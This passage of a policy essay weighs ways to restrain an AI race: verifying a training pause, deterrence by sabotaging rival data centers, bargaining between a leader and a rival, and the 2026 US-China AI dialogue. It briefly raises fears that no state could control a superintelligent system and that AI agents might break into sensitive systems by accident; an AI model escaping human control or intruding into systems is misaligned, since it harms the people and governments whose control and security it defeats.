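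Two governments could not do this alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that would pressure other states with sanctions and export controls and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects. They would also form the first executive council.

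A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the ceiling in three days, so inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began. If they failed, the other parties would be at a serious disadvantage because they would have stopped.

But they would still have their chips. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A rival that restarted a million H100s could match this in less than four days. It would be like a state in Deudney's scheme that had dismantled its weapons but kept the means to rebuild them. This reserve would help only if the rival learned of the cheating in time, and it would not make up for a year of secret research into better methods.

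Scher and colleagues want the halt mainly because they fear that nobody could control a superintelligent system, not even the state that built it. A government that shared this fear would have little reason to cheat, but it would still have to watch governments that did not share it.

They acknowledge that the treaty would end the United States' lead, deprive people of some benefits of better AI and risk exposing secrets. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist.

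### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals can restrain each other without agreeing to a limit. They expect a state that sees a rival seeking dominance through AI to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. Fear of sabotage would discourage each state from seeking dominance. They argue that this standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments build data centers away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

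A government would still have to know when to act and what to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor evidence of how far a project has advanced, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a response. He also warns that the espionage this would require could cause a conflict.

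False alarms would be especially dangerous. Suppose one large training run in 50 crosses the line, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of these but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 16 percent of their alarms would be correct. Under Daley's arrangement, a false alarm leads to questions and perhaps a visit, but here it could lead to an attack on a commercial data center.

Supporters can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government may hesitate to start a project worth tens of billions of dollars if there is even a moderate chance that a rival will destroy it. This is plausible for a project in a few large buildings, but less so if the state can spread the work among small sites or if success would bring lasting dominance.

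An attack may also destroy the means of observation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Iran shut inspectors out and the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of the uranium. A state whose largest data centers had been attacked would probably hide the next ones. Good security can limit observation even in peacetime. Developers need it to protect model weights from theft, but a rival that can't see into a laboratory may assume the worst.

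### When the leader expects to win

All four arrangements assume that both sides would prefer the deal to no deal. Daley concedes that this may be false. If a large enough lead in AI gave the leading side a lasting monopoly, the weaker side would welcome advance warning, but the leader would give up part of its advantage by providing it.

A simple calculation shows what the leader would want in return. Suppose lasting dominance is worth 1, and being dominated or suffering a disaster is worth 0. Suppose also that a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster for both sides, and that otherwise the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the leader and 0.27 to its rival. If an agreement prevents the disaster and the two can divide the whole value of 1, both gain as long as the leader gets between 0.63 and 0.73, so the leader would refuse an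 equal split. If the leader thought disaster impossible and expected to spend little on the race, there would be nothing to bargain over, however well each side could observe the other.

The leader might therefore accept a deal that preserved some of its lead. Daley raises the related objection that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other, while AI may offer no such balance. But states have signed unequal limits before. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower limit because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. It lasted until Japan, which resented the ratio, gave notice in 1934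 that it would leave.

The naval treaty suggests that a weaker power accepts an unequal deal only while it doubts it can do better. Chris McGuire, a former American official, similarly says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. Competitors can copy methods, steal weights or train on the outputs of a leader's models, and both the United States and China would still have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A leader therefore has reason to doubt that it can win outright, but less reason if it expects AI to automate research or find a defense against nuclear weapons.

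### Open and closed societies

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that the United States would lose even from an agreement that looked fair, because American courts and agencies would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it. They also think China wants regulation because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They recommend that the United States move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud access and expertise.

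The Biological Weapons Convention is strong evidence for the first part of their argument. The United States, the more open superpower, complied, while the closed Soviet Union cheated for years. But the treaty had no verification. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while American inspectors were present. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar. The Soviet Union had cheated again, but the United States could see the construction and had time to apply pressure.

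Dodge and Hochberg reply in effect that nobody could see the equivalent in AI. The same model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins, with no change that an inspector could count. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they then edited it. The argument applies to agreements that restrict how people use a model, but it is weaker against a limit on all large training runs.

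They also say that chips, weights and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet their own policy depends on knowing where the chips go. As evidence that governments enforce the present controls badly, they cite a Singapore fraud case over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If these leaks would ruin a treaty, they also weaken export controls, which have to work without China's help, whereas an agreement would at least give inspectors a right to ask where a chip was.

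Their other precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology and indirectly helped some countries build weapons. This is a good reason not to offer advanced chips or expertise as a reward for compliance. It is a weaker argument against an agreement that transfers neither.

Unequal openness remains a problem even with inspections. Journalists, courts and employees would help expose American violations, while foreign inspectors might be the only outside check on a secret Chinese project. Identical rules could therefore leave the two sides with very different chances of being caught. The United States would have reason to ask for more access in China than it gave at home, which China would have reason to refuse.

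### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials have started talking about AI, but they have announced no limit that either side could verify. China's Commerce Ministry said they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

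Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to continue the dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

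Bessent's proposed subjects included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both governments want to prevent these dangers whatever the other is building, so they can discuss them without first solving verification.

The incident channel would depend on what each government knew and chose to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive systems in the other country, it is unclear how either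 government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A message through the channel might help, but the receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits a kind of behavior that outsiders can hardly observe. It extends an understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

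The two governments have described the agreement differently. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, notes that China's Foreign Ministry named no specific limits on military systems and that Washington has not explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

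United Daily News reported that the next round of the official dialogue would take place on November 27, but this has not been confirmed. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared test methods could be a small step toward the joint experiments that Daley recommends, but they would not give either government access to the other's models. Neither side has announced verification of limits on AI as a topic.

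The broader US-China relationship leaves little room for further agreement. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centers, and Beijing objected. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
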